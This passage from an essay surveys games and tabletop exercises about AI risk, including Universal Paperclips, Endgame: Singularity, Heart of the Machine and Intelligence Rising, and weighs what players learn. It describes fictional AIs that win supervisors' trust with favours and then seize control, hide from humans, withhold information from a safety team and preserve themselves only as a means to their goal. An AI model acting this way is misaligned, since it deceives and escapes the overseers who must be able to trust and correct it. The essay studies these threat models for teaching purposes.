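A designer can also start with a wide range for the limit and narrow it during play. For example, after an AI deceives its operators or briefly escapes from a lab, scientists in the game might announce a better estimate. Players then have time to respond, so defeat feels less arbitrary.

In a similar test by Hurlstone and colleagues, players in two conditions began with a threshold range of $0 to $240 and received an unexpected warning before the sixth round. One warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and the other to between $108 and $132. Only the warning with the narrower range significantly raised contributions. Groups that received it paid $124 on average, slightly more than groups that had known the threshold from the start.

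If the threshold had been $120, 70% of the groups with the narrow warning would have escaped, compared with 40% after the wide warning and 30% after none. Each condition had only ten groups, and the difference between 70% and 30% wasn't statistically significant. People also tended to pay less than complete safety required. With the narrow warning, a group would have been safe if each member had paid $22, but only two of the ten groups paid that much.

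A vague incident may therefore change little in a multiplayer game, while a precise one gives players nearly as much information as a visible limit would. Precise warnings also risk teaching people to expect a clear warning before a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warnings of a tipping point can be false alarms, fail to appear or come too late to act on. In the invented game with ten research labs and no safety labs, suppose players learn from an incident at a count of 600 that the limit is between 700 and 900. The counter rises by 10 a turn, so disaster is 10 to 30 turns away. If a safety lab takes 15 turns to build, a player who waited for the warning before starting one may be too late.

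## Games in which the player is the AI

In the games described so far, players are rulers or developers, and the dangerous AI is represented mostly by a number on a counter. In another group of games, the player takes on the role and goal of the AI and learns by playing which steps serve that goal. Playing as the AI could show why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would harm anyone, which CSER's mod leaves to its encyclopedia to explain.

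The best-known example is Universal Paperclips, which Frank Lantz, director of New York University's Game Center, released free on the web in October 2017. It consists almost entirely of text, buttons and very large numbers. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, two million people played it.

### Bostrom's paperclips and Lantz's game

Lantz took his theme from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. In it, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals and creates a machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Unlike the agent whose goal was exactly 32 paperclips, this machine could never make enough to meet its goal. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

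Paperclips work as the example because nobody has strong feelings about them. Goals such as curing cancer or winning wars would distract people from the point, according to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reports that Bostrom also wanted to correct the habit of imagining superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd.

Universal Paperclips is a clicker game, a genre in which players repeat a simple action to collect something, then spend what they have collected on ways to collect it faster. The genre grew partly out of parody. Ian Bogost, the scholar behind procedural rhetoric, made Cow Clicker in 2010 to mock Facebook games. Players could click their cow once every six hours. When Lantz told Bogost how to make the game more fun, Bogost replied that Lantz was missing the point.

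Lantz had been following the AI safety debate and thought it a perfect theme for a clicker. He explained in GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* that such games already give players direct experience of "ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, a paper he co-wrote with colleagues including Isaksen and Togelius, lists good and bad scenarios in which people and superintelligent machines might play together.

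In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, Lantz said he wasn't trying to convey a specific message and hoped the game would be "playable philosophy". But he knew from the beginning that the AI would do wonderful things for its human keepers to prove its loyalty, then abandon them as soon as it could.

### From one paperclip to all matter

The game opens with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells paperclips, sets the price and buys wire. Machines soon replace the clicking, and marketing raises demand. Money is the first instrumental goal, because it buys everything else. The AI is still weak at this stage. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, a player who runs out of wire and money can beg for more wire, but loses some of the humans' trust by doing so.

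Trust determines how much computing power the AI has. Each point allows one more processor, which produces the "operations" spent on research, or one more unit of memory, which stores them. The AI starts with two points at 2,000 paperclips and earns another at 3,000, 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and so on, where each milestone is the sum of the previous two. The milestones soon become too far apart to rely on. A player who has made 14.9 billion paperclips has earned only about 35 points this way, according to figures from the Universal Paperclips Wiki.

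The player therefore earns trust by doing people favours. A cure for male baldness earns 20 points of trust, a solution to climate change 15 and world peace 12. These favours are useful to the AI only because they earn trust. Once trust reaches 85, the player can also give the supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000, and the price doubles with each purchase.

These rules give the player a reason to seek computing power, and to seek people's trust as the way to get it. At 100 points, the player can spend all the trust at once to release the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The drones bring the world under the AI's control, and trust is useless from then on. The player has acted out Bostrom's warning about a system that cooperates while it is weak. The game also shows how competent supervisors could mistakenly trust such a system. The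 AI really did cure baldness and end war, and its supervisors could not tell from these favours whether it cared about people or just wanted more processors.

In the second stage, the player turns the Earth into paperclips. Drones harvest matter and make it into wire, factories make the wire into paperclips, and solar farms power them all. Matter and energy are now the instrumental goals. Building anything uses up paperclips, so a player who wants the most paperclips has to keep spending them. In an example from 50 Years of Text Games, 18 factories make 1.3 quadrillion paperclips a second, and building another factory takes 22 quadrillion. If the new factory works as well as the others, it makes that many in about five minutes. It also needs more wire and power, so the player has a reason to build more drones and solar farms.

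Human beings have vanished from the screen by this time. The player never chooses to kill them, and the game never shows it happening.

The third stage begins when the player has saved enough operations, power and paperclips to leave Earth. Probes that copy themselves spread through space and build more drones and factories. The player, who earlier had to earn trust, now assigns it to the probes. Probes with more trust work better, but some of them abandon the goal of making paperclips, which the game calls value drift. In another example from 50 Years of Text Games, the player has launched 2,385 probes, which have 77.6 octillion descendants. About 8% of these have drifted and are attacking the rest. The player needs copies, weapons and a way to keep the copies loyal, and so faces the alignment problem that the human supervisors failed to solve.

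At the end, the only matter left is the AI's own machinery. The defeated drifters offer exile in a new world, where the player starts again with a small bonus. A player who refuses can take the AI apart and turn it into paperclips. One of the last projects, according to the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Disassemble the Swarm*, dismantles all the drones to recover "trace amounts of clips". Survival was therefore an instrumental goal like the others, and the AI protected itself only for as long as that produced more paperclips.

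### An AI in hiding

Endgame: Singularity is a strategy game about an AI created accidentally by an error in self-modifying code. The player, as the AI, has to escape from the computer it started on, then from the world, and finally from the universe. Computers at the AI's bases do the research needed to escape, but groups of people, some of them secret, will destroy a base if they suspect what it is. According to MobyGames' *Endgame*, the AI can also use its computers to earn money and buy robots, which let it act in the physical world.

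Concealment is the most prominent instrumental goal here. More computers speed up research but also give people more to find. A player who has lost a base because people found it has a practical reason to hide, even without hating anyone. *rogue subroutine*, by awarewolfgames, is a two-hour homage to the game that similarly combines hidden bases, research and interference with the humans' search.

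Endgame: Singularity, though, leaves out the step in the takeover argument where an AI seeks survival only as a means to some other goal. The game's AI hides because it wants to live, and this is the first thing the player learns about it. People in the game also destroy the AI's bases on mere suspicion, so the player can reasonably see hiding as self-defence.

### An AI with a choice of characters

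Arcen Games released the full version of Heart of the Machine on 6 March 2026. The player is a newly conscious AI in a futuristic city run by corporations. The AI acts through androids and vehicles that can fight, investigate, talk to residents or rescue stray cats. The company that released the AI tolerates much of its behavior in the hope of profiting from it. Len Hafer, who reviewed the game for PC Gamer, found this believable.

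Hafer describes the ultimate goal as becoming more intelligent by collecting processing power. Server farms supply it at first. Later it becomes more efficient to plug thousands of human brains into a simulated world and use part of their capacity, with or without people's consent. The player otherwise largely decides how the AI treats people. Hafer sent armed robots to kill slum landlords and moved the tenants into free public housing. Other players might start a cult, manipulate humans into a world war or try to exterminate them. According to an earlier PC Gamer article, players can also rule kindly as dictators or run the economy from hiding. In that article, the designer, Chris Park, described two main endings, one devoted to "committing ALL the war crimes" and the other to construction, with very little combat.

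The city also has a Doom tracker. Some misfortune strikes about every 100 turns, from the death of a useful character to a deadly virus. After 1,000 turns, by default, a final disaster leaves the city in ruins. The tracker resembles the counter in CSER's mod, but it mainly measures time, and the player can move to another timeline and start again with some of the AI's upgrades. Hafer hadn't managed to prevent the final disaster in more than 50 hours of play.

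Heart of the Machine models takeover because its rules give the AI reasons to gain power over people. Not all games about AI do this. Higher Plain Games' *Feed The AI* (2026) reviews a recent incremental game, the same broad genre as Universal Paperclips, and describes its upgrades as tied to a story with meaningful choices. That description would fit a game about running a data centre as well as one about takeover.

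### Reasons without malice

Supporters of these games think playing as the AI teaches the danger better than playing as a ruler does. The evidence is opinion from designers, who have explained what they hoped for, and critics, who have described their own reactions. These accounts don't measure what players learned.

Players of Universal Paperclips take over the world without disliking anyone in it. They release the drones because that is the next way to make more paperclips. They work out through their own actions how a machine could be dangerous without malice, which is how Bogost thinks procedural rhetoric works. The game also teaches players about an AI's goal, which the mod's rules leave out. The paperclips could just as easily be staples, which supports the argument because Bostrom claims that very different goals lead to the same steps.

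In Wired, Eliezer Yudkowsky praised the game for helping people understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". He also approved of the AI building its HypnoDrones but not releasing them until it is ready, so that there is no long war with humanity.

Lantz also thinks players experience something like the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal. They are intelligent, yet they become completely absorbed in a number they had no reason to care about an hour before. Schmalzer (2020), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, also argues that the game leads players to think like the machine, and compares their absorption to that of slot machine players. Schmalzer qualifies this claim by adding that player and computer also withdraw from each other, which makes the game partly a commentary on video games.

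But players' absorption in the game is weak support for the orthogonality thesis. Players make paperclips to enjoy themselves, and they stop when it gets boring. Making paperclips is an instrumental goal for them, whereas an AI like Bostrom's would have it as a final goal and would have no other pursuits to return to.

People also draw different lessons from the game, and a player can evidently finish it without thinking much about AI safety. The PCGamesInsider.biz writer took it to be about consumerism, a reading Lantz welcomed. A reviewer quoted by 50 Years of Text Games found the parallel with capitalism hard to avoid. Emanuel Maiberg of Motherboard enjoyed the game so much that it embarrassed him, but admitted that he couldn't work out what Lantz was trying to say.

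### A human mind in the machine

Bostrom chose paperclips to stop people from imagining a human-like machine, but a game in which a person plays the AI gives the machine a human mind again. Vice's critic describes feeling fear and grief while dismantling the AI's last machines, and guilt at using up the final inches of wire too quickly. These feelings make the ending memorable, but a paperclip maximizer would have none of them. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes playing as less like being an AI than like being an amateur researcher who lends an AI some processing power to rehearse an extinction.

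The player is no cleverer than the people the AI defeats. The player achieves world peace by pressing a button that uses up 30,000 operations and 15,000 units of another resource, without needing to know how it could be done. This is probably unavoidable, since a designer can't write down a plan that only a superintelligence could think of. Players therefore learn why an AI might want to take over, but very little about whether it could. Someone who doubts that any machine could outwit humanity will find that the game just assumes it.

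Designers can imitate some advantages of superior intelligence. The forum writer who proposed a role-playing game in which the players are the AI suggested letting them pause the game to talk for as long as they like, which represents faster thinking, and undo their mistakes, which represents better judgment. Heart of the Machine similarly lets players carry their knowledge into a new timeline. Players with these powers still have human ideas, but can use them more effectively than the humans in the game.

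Players also have less freedom to discover the AI's reasons than the viewpoint implies. In Universal Paperclips, Lantz has already decided that takeover serves the goal, and players can reach the second stage only through the HypnoDrones. Vice's critic mentions that some players do keep the AI from overstepping its role, but the game has no further content for them.

Thorstad disputes this step because an agent that cares about several things may not pursue power just because it is useful. The AI in Universal Paperclips cares only about paperclips, so the game does not address this objection. The game is a good demonstration of what follows if an AI has one unlimited goal and enough ability, but it does not show whether training would produce such an AI.

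### Enjoying the takeover

Strategy games make expansion enjoyable, so a player who is the AI enjoys conquering humanity. The problem discussed earlier was that designers might reward players for racing towards a disaster. Here the disaster itself counts as success, and the player loses no points if humanity goes extinct.

Hafer felt free to experiment with what the review calls the "outright evil possibilities" in *Heart of the Machine*, partly because a fresh timeline was always available, and twice mentions wanting "to see what happens". Crawford refused to reward this kind of curiosity in *Balance of Power*. The other PC Gamer writer recommends *Heart of the Machine* as catharsis for anyone who prefers their AI to be "a fictional bogeyman". The writer thinks a real AI would be far more likely to destroy the world by accident than by design. Since the recommendation treats deliberate conquest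 as fantasy, it is hardly a sign that the game had made AI takeover seem more plausible.

A player's enjoyment can still help teach the risk if it turns to unease. Vice's critic felt "slightly scared" while cackling at the AI's audacity, and came to dread winning. The counter showing how much of the universe had been explored contributed to this effect, because it stayed at zero for hours and then suddenly raced towards 100%. Lantz likes clickers because he thinks people have little natural feeling for exponential growth and that a game lets them experience it directly.

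The critic also noticed how little the game shows of the people outside the AI's goal. Demand for paperclips might reach 30,000%, but the game never shows a society that needs so many. This omission fits an AI that treats people only as customers and, later, as raw material. It also lets players who aren't inclined to imagine these people feel nothing but satisfaction.

### Kind machines and cruel ones

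Letting the player choose the AI's character creates a different problem. If one player can make the AI a gentle guardian and another can make the same AI a mass murderer, players may easily conclude that everything depends on whether the AI is nice. The takeover argument is that developers may want a kind AI and fail to build one. In Heart of the Machine, the AI has whatever values the player feels like giving it, and no programmer's choice of goal explains them.

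A player who tries both the benefactor and the tyrant could learn a better lesson from the game, that a machine's good intentions don't remove its reasons to collect power. This is close to the instrumental convergence thesis. Both characters want processing power, and Hafer's well-meant housing scheme still involved an AI deciding by itself who should die and where everybody else should live. But the rules also make greater intelligence the goal of the game, so the player may regard processing power as just the score.

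Universal Paperclips avoids the question of character by fixing the AI's goal, but it too leaves out the original error. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* quotes Bostrom blaming well-meaning programmers who make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". The game starts after that mistake, and the player knows exactly what the AI's goal is, whereas the supervisors' whole difficulty is not knowing it.

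Only the drifting probes reverse this. The player made them, needs them, can't supervise octillions of them, and learns the goals of some of them when those probes attack. A game could also include the mistake by having one player write the AI's goal and a second player pursue it as literally as possible. The first player would see a sensible-looking goal lead to bad results without the second needing to be cruel.

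## Role-play exercises with a human referee

If one player writes an AI's goal and another pursues it as literally as possible, the game needs a referee to decide what happens when they disagree. In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in a simulation guided by a facilitator, who acts as referee and narrator and decides the results of their actions. Shahar Avin, who managed CSER's Civilization mod, also helped create Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about competing governments and AI companies. Players of Intelligence Rising can attempt anything they can describe, unlike players of the mod, who are limited to what its makers programmed.

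### From free role-play to fixed rules

In July 2017, six months before the mod came out, Avin took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. The game "did not end well", according to the project's history in CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin spent the next two years developing the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

The early games had hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) explains that players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of in the time available. The organisers asked them to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten was meant to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 their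 world had 17.1% unemployment, a basic income that helped keep most people content, and a Chinese plan to settle 10,000 people on Mars. It also had artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any kind of thinking people can. Insiders' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

Outcomes in these games depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works, and the games varied so much that patterns were hard to find. At a five-day workshop at FHI in late summer 2019, the team and several collaborators added a fixed set of organisations, a technology tree and rules about resources to the exercise. According to CSER, the rules made sessions more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part and reduced the expertise the facilitator needed.

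Play moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic. For the online version, the designers simplified the technology tree and added victory conditions for teams, collective losses, and a list of harms that AI products can cause. In 2023 they added a policy tree, which draws on recent research into how governments could regulate advanced AI.

### One turn

Players usually form four teams, often of two or three people each: the American government, the Chinese government, and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years.

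The facilitator begins by describing the state of the world, and the teams negotiate. Each team then chooses two policy actions and divides its AI researchers, which the rules call talent, among research projects. With only two actions, a government that wants to regulate AI, court an ally and spy on a rival has to postpone one of them. The players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one of the two actions to be public, but the other action and the research can be secret.

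All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give many examples of moves from their games, and four of them could make up part of a single turn:

- The American government offers more visas to AI researchers.
- Tencent recruits researchers through its popular video games.
- China secretly tries to break into Alphabet's systems and copy its research.
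- An American company signs a treaty promising to finish all its safety work before making AI more capable, then breaks the promise in secret.

The facilitator resolves everything at once by rolling six-sided dice, counting each 5 or 6 as a success. A research project gets one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. If a single success is enough, a project has a 33% chance with one unit, 70% with three and 91% with six. Everyone hears the public results, but only the teams concerned learn the secret ones. The company might learn that its secret research has worked, but not that China now has a copy.

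Teams commit simultaneously, so a team that suspects a rival of racing must act before it knows whether it is right. It finds out only after two years have passed in the game.

### Technology, power and concerns

The technology tree has two lanes, one for AI that understands language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complicated environments. At the fourth level, teams can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either an AGI, which in this game means an agent pursuing goals, or Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together can do what a general one could.

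Teams benefit from AI long before they get that far. In the briefing slides, a first general language model gives its owner one more unit of talent. It also allows a text-completion product worth one unit of budget and automated propaganda worth one unit of soft power. Each advance gives a team more resources for developing the next. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all the games they had run by then, players kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous.

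Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard power (military force), soft power (persuading people and shaping laws) and cyber power (hacking and defending against it). A team wins if it leads in any of these four by three points for a full turn, or if it safely develops an AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if anyone develops one without adequate safety measures, or if a shared measure called global stability falls to zero.

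New AI products lower that stability by creating "concerns", such as misinformation or unemployment, which teams have to use actions on. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. At that pace it would reach zero around turn six, so a world can collapse before anyone builds the final AI. In CSER's mod, by contrast, AI risk does no harm until it ends the game.

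### Rolling for safety

In Intelligence Rising, whether the final AI is safe depends on a dice roll. Safety research improves the odds, and the facilitator judges how safe the AI is before the team deploying it rolls. Facilitators have differed slightly in how they judge this, so two groups that have done the same research might face different odds. Players typically still have to roll even after everybody has kept a treaty, whereas players of the mod know they will survive if they keep the counter below 800.

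More than one team often reaches the final level on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each team has an 80% chance of success, the world's chance is 80% with one team deploying, 64% with two and 51% with three. Armstrong and colleagues' race model leaves this danger out. In Intelligence Rising, a joint project helps partly because it means fewer rolls.

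Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice. Players probably feel this when they have negotiated for hours and then watch a die decide the outcome. But the designers chose to represent their uncertainty with a roll, and the odds are somebody's estimate. A die roll also doesn't show why an AI might be unsafe. As with the mod's counter, players can see that something went wrong, but they can learn what it was only from the facilitator's story.

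### Patterns in 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games, lasting almost 200 hours in total, between September 2020 and July 2024. They later pooled their impressions with the help of a fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the games, so much of the account below relies on memory. The account also excludes games played with the policy tree.

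The companies almost always raced when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments that AI safety was important, but assigned most of their own researchers to making AI more capable. Once the final level was near, they rushed to complete the missing safety research and tried to get governments to pay for it.

In almost all games, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy the final AI the option to wait. No team waited because of imminent safety concerns, although many players already knew about AI risk. This is the most telling of the patterns because the option was explicit. But the choice came at the end of a long session, when deploying was the obvious way to finish the story and waiting might have let someone else win.

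Players were sometimes willing to pause before anyone reached AGI. The facilitators report that this often prevented a catastrophe, though they thought it perhaps less realistic. But it seems that no player who already had AGI would put off using it.

**Theft.** Teams regularly stole each other's research or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Victims often discovered near the end that they had lost a lead they had spent the whole game building. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI and the other in hacking, so a theft on the last turn could turn one contender into two. Pooling a company's defences with its government's didn't always prevent theft, because a dice roll still decided whether an attack succeeded.

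The rules encourage some of this. Teams can win through cyber power and use it in secret, and a stolen technology is as good as one they developed themselves. The facilitators also noticed that players seemed to regard hacking as less of a breach of norms than military force, though the rules don't require that view.

**National blocs.** The people playing China and its technology company often spent most turns planning together at the same table, even though the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with their government too, but they tended to want something in return, such as lighter regulation. They also secretly acted without its approval much more often than Chinese companies did.

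Later in the game, China often nationalised its company, while the United States more often settled for a partnership. The facilitators think this gave China an advantage. They contributed to it by making American teams that tried to nationalise a company pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the facilitators say they have become more accepting over the years of the idea of China winning the race. This is weak evidence about China, because the players were mostly American and European, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. They may have shown what they themselves would do if they led a government that could give orders to its companies.

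**Late regulation.** Government teams mostly dealt with harms that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing the final AI. When a government did act firmly at the start, it sometimes shifted to other goals in later turns. Elections also distracted the American team, which faces one every two turns. A Republican president who succeeded a Democrat often abandoned existing agreements. The facilitators add that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways and that even Americans found it hard to switch parties quickly.

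The designers deliberately let companies get ahead of governments that don't take the initiative, so late regulation in the game is poor evidence that real governments will regulate late. The players themselves were responsible for not using the opportunity they had, which the facilitators attributed partly to a lack of ideas. A policy tree might help by showing players their options.

In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computer chips led China to seize the factories of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by force. This set American companies back and made the world less stable, but it didn't stop AI development.

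Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, preferably early and with a way to verify compliance. Few games reached an agreement to slow down or to develop the final AI together. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and told them how easy it would be to cheat. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. A player who had been negotiating in good faith might have kept the agreement if nobody had asked, whereas a real government would think of cheating without a prompt.

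### Giving the AI a player

*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. A teaching guide to the scenario, also called *AI 2027*, reports that its writers used roughly 25 tabletop exercises while developing it. They have since given the exercise to other groups to run. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing for one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a game that begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and programs as well as the company's best engineers.

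| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | Two years | One to three months |
| Usual span | 10 to 14 years | 6 to 24 months, if half-hour turns fill the session |
| Roles | States and companies | Also the company's safety team, the press and public, and the AIs |
| Players' aim | Win without everyone losing | Act as the role realistically would |
| Length | About four hours | Three to four hours |

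The two exercises assume different speeds of AI progress. Governments in Intelligence Rising have a decade, and their usual mistake is wasting it. In the AI Futures exercise, AI is already speeding up its own development when play starts, and an agreement that takes a year to negotiate may come too late. This exercise assumes from the start that AI progress can be that fast, which is the main point a skeptic would dispute.

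A person also plays the AIs. In Intelligence Rising, a safety roll at the end decides the AI's goals, but a player in the AI's role can answer the safety team's questions, withhold information, or offer the government a deal. The other players have to decide from what the AI says and does whether to trust it. This is closer than any counter to the problem the supervisors face in Universal Paperclips.

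A human referee also makes superintelligence easier to represent than it is in software. The person playing the AI may have no idea how to break into a secure network, but can announce the attempt and let the facilitator, whom the Montréal group calls "Reality", decide whether something that clever would succeed. Whether an AI could really do this is one of the most disputed steps in the takeover argument, but in the game the answer depends on one person's opinion, helped by dice when that person is unsure.

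There is also some circularity. Exercises helped shape the *AI 2027* scenario, which the Montréal listing recommends as background reading. Players who then produce a similar future may be repeating what they have read.

### A wargame on film

In 2026 a much more prominent group played a game about AI on camera. The documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*, but SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), a festival listing, credits its wargame to the entrepreneur Marc Warner. The cast includes the retired American general Stanley McChrystal, the British general Patrick Sanders, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Docville's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), another festival's listing, describes a geopolitical role-play set ten years in the future, which is closer to Avin's time span than to the AI Futures Project's.

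Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising*, a fundraising appeal from film-makers, proposes running wargames for governments around the world and pairing screenings with "wargame tasters" for the public. This would be one way to reach more people than can sit at a table. But a viewer watches other people make decisions and misses the experience of making a bad one, which role-play is supposed to provide.

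A film also goes out of date. El Hype's review *Intelligence Rising* argues that AI moves too fast for conventional documentaries, which risk covering outdated debates. In a live exercise, a facilitator can change the opening situation from one week to the next. But the core rules of Intelligence Rising's online version hardly changed during the 43 games. Its designers had cast the players as large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and they acknowledge that the game had little room for the startups that came to lead the field.

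### What a referee can do that software can't

The greatest advantage of a referee is that players can make moves nobody planned for. Avin and colleagues saw players start new organisations and invent products that weren't in the rules. In Civilization, players can set up a joint laboratory with inspectors from both sides only if a modder has already added one. This freedom matters in a game about AI risk because many proposed remedies are institutions, and people disagree about how those should work. Players who draft a treaty and then see a rival exploit a gap in it learn something about treaties that they couldn't learn by clicking a "sign treaty" button.

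Hidden information alone may not require a referee. Computer games can hide information too, as Civilization does with most of the map until players explore it. A referee is more useful when a secret move is also an original one. If China bribes employees of an American laboratory, somebody has to decide whether the laboratory notices, and programmers can't write a rule for every such scheme. A referee can decide in a few seconds, though perhaps inconsistently.

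The facilitator can also explain what happened. The last turn is followed by a debrief, a guided discussion that links events in the game to the real world. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, the facilitator reveals everything that was secret, and players discuss how well they served their role's goals, what surprised them, and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagreed with. The mod's main arguments are left in an encyclopedia, but a facilitator can raise them while players still remember the decisions they apply to.

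The debrief is also a chance to say which rules are simplifications. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, partly to surprise players and partly to keep the political world familiar. They say that they stress this in every debrief. Players of the mod get no such warning about the gap between AI research and AI safety. (As it turned out, real progress stayed closer to the sped-up version than the designers had expected, to their chagrin.)

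As another argument for role-play, Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, but groups who acted out the roles together predicted the real decisions much more accurately. This supports using role-play to work out how rivals may treat each other. It offers less support for what an exercise implies about AI itself, because no player acts out the technology tree.

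### Four hours and somebody else's opinions

A game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher said the team had spent a lot of time trying to make it even shorter "and it just doesn't work". Online games reach people who can't travel, but players get distracted by email, and the facilitators found it harder to keep track of the many private chats.

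Role-play exercises reach few people. Most of the 43 games had 8 to 12 participants, and five at conferences had between 20 and 60, for a total of about 400 to 750 people in nearly four years. Universal Paperclips has reached thousands of times as many, and nobody has to be there to run it. Role-play is therefore a very slow way to make the public aware of the risk. It makes more sense for the few people who may have to make decisions about it, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play.

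Enthusiasts can spread the format. *Rehearsing the future*, a forum post in favour of tabletop exercises, argues that they give classrooms and non-profits a tool once reserved for militaries and policy elites. One player of Intelligence Rising wrote a simpler version for others to try, *AGI development role playing game*, which takes 8 to 20 players and has five rounds that each cover three years. The organisers have to invent each group's secret goals, resources and weaknesses themselves, and they need to understand AI development to do it well.

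The most serious drawback is that the facilitator's opinions can shape the outcome. A video game's argument depends on rules that anyone can test by playing again, whereas much of the argument in a refereed exercise depends on rulings the facilitator makes on the spot. A facilitator who thinks treaties are fragile can make them fail more often by sincerely judging that a secret project would escape inspection. Dice limit this only a little, since the facilitator decides when to roll and often sets the odds.

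Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators designed the exercise, ran it, interpreted it and wrote the paper, and that new facilitators came through their professional networks. Gruetzemacher also told Axios that he hoped the exercise would help the administration see the need for coordination on AI. That hope is reasonable, but good endings in his games also nearly always came from coordination. Players can't rerun the same game with a different facilitator to find out how much the facilitator contributed to that result.

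Players in a role-play exercise can object to a ruling they think is wrong and hear the reason for it. The facilitator may then change the ruling, whereas a player of the mod can't get the number 800 changed by objecting to it. The chance to object helps players who know enough to use it, but a newcomer to AI policy has as little basis for questioning an expert facilitator as for questioning a rule published under Cambridge's name.

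Military wargamers sometimes have a separate group of adjudicators, called a white cell, so that players are less likely to suspect the facilitator of steering the result. An AI exercise could do the same and include someone who doubts the takeover argument. That would make the rulings fairer and the disagreements visible, but it would need several experts for every dozen players.

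## What has been measured in games about AI risk

Even when an exercise has a skeptic among its adjudicators, researchers can tell whether the players learned anything only with evidence from the players themselves. Some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. The table lists five, from weakest to strongest, for an invented game that tries to teach 100 players what an instrumental goal is.

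| Evidence | Invented result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and reviews | 50,000 downloads and kind reviews | Whether anyone understood the idea |
| Players' own reports | 80 players say they learned something | Whether they really did |
| Before-and-after test | 40 players can explain the idea before play and 60 afterwards | Whether they would have improved anyway |
| Controlled trial | Among 100 similar people, chosen at random not to play, the number rises from 40 to 52 | Whether the difference lasts |
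| Delayed follow-up | Three months later, 47 players and 46 non-players can explain it | Whether players use the idea outside the game |

Comparing players with non-players matters because almost anyone may do better on a test the second time. In this example, the before-and-after test alone would suggest that the game taught the idea to 20 people, but it taught only about eight of them. Three months later, the players' advantage over non-players has nearly gone.

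### The Civilization mod

The known evidence about the effects of CSER's mod comes from press coverage, a few reviews and the closed group of testers, whose responses were mixed. None of the announcements, interviews and articles described in earlier sections mentions a study of what players learned, though one could exist. These sources don't show whether a typical player finishes the mod with a better understanding of AI risk.

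Reviews are more useful for finding a game's faults than for measuring what players learn. The Rock Paper Shotgun review shows that an attentive player can miss the mod's encyclopedia entries, but it doesn't show how often this happens. CSER could find out by asking players after a game why a superintelligence might be dangerous.

Universal Paperclips has reached far more people, but the evidence is of the same kind, mostly the reactions of a handful of critics.

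### What players say they learned

After more than 30 events, each with between 3 and 70 participants, Avin and colleagues gave preliminary findings on the role-play exercise that became Intelligence Rising. They wrote that satisfaction "appears high", that most players were interested in playing again, and that many wanted to read more about the organisations, roles or strategies in the game. These are the designers' impressions of the feedback, not test results, but the interest in further reading is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recruit people to the field.

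They also observed that the exercise was more useful for everyone when players already knew something about AI and about how governments and companies make decisions, which is less encouraging for teaching beginners.

The player who wrote *AGI development role playing game*, the simpler version of Intelligence Rising, called the original "very entertaining". Writing a new version takes more effort than giving a good rating, so it is a fairly strong sign of enthusiasm. But the writer may well have cared about AI risk already. They had played with members of several groups, including one in Delft for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement work on AI risk.

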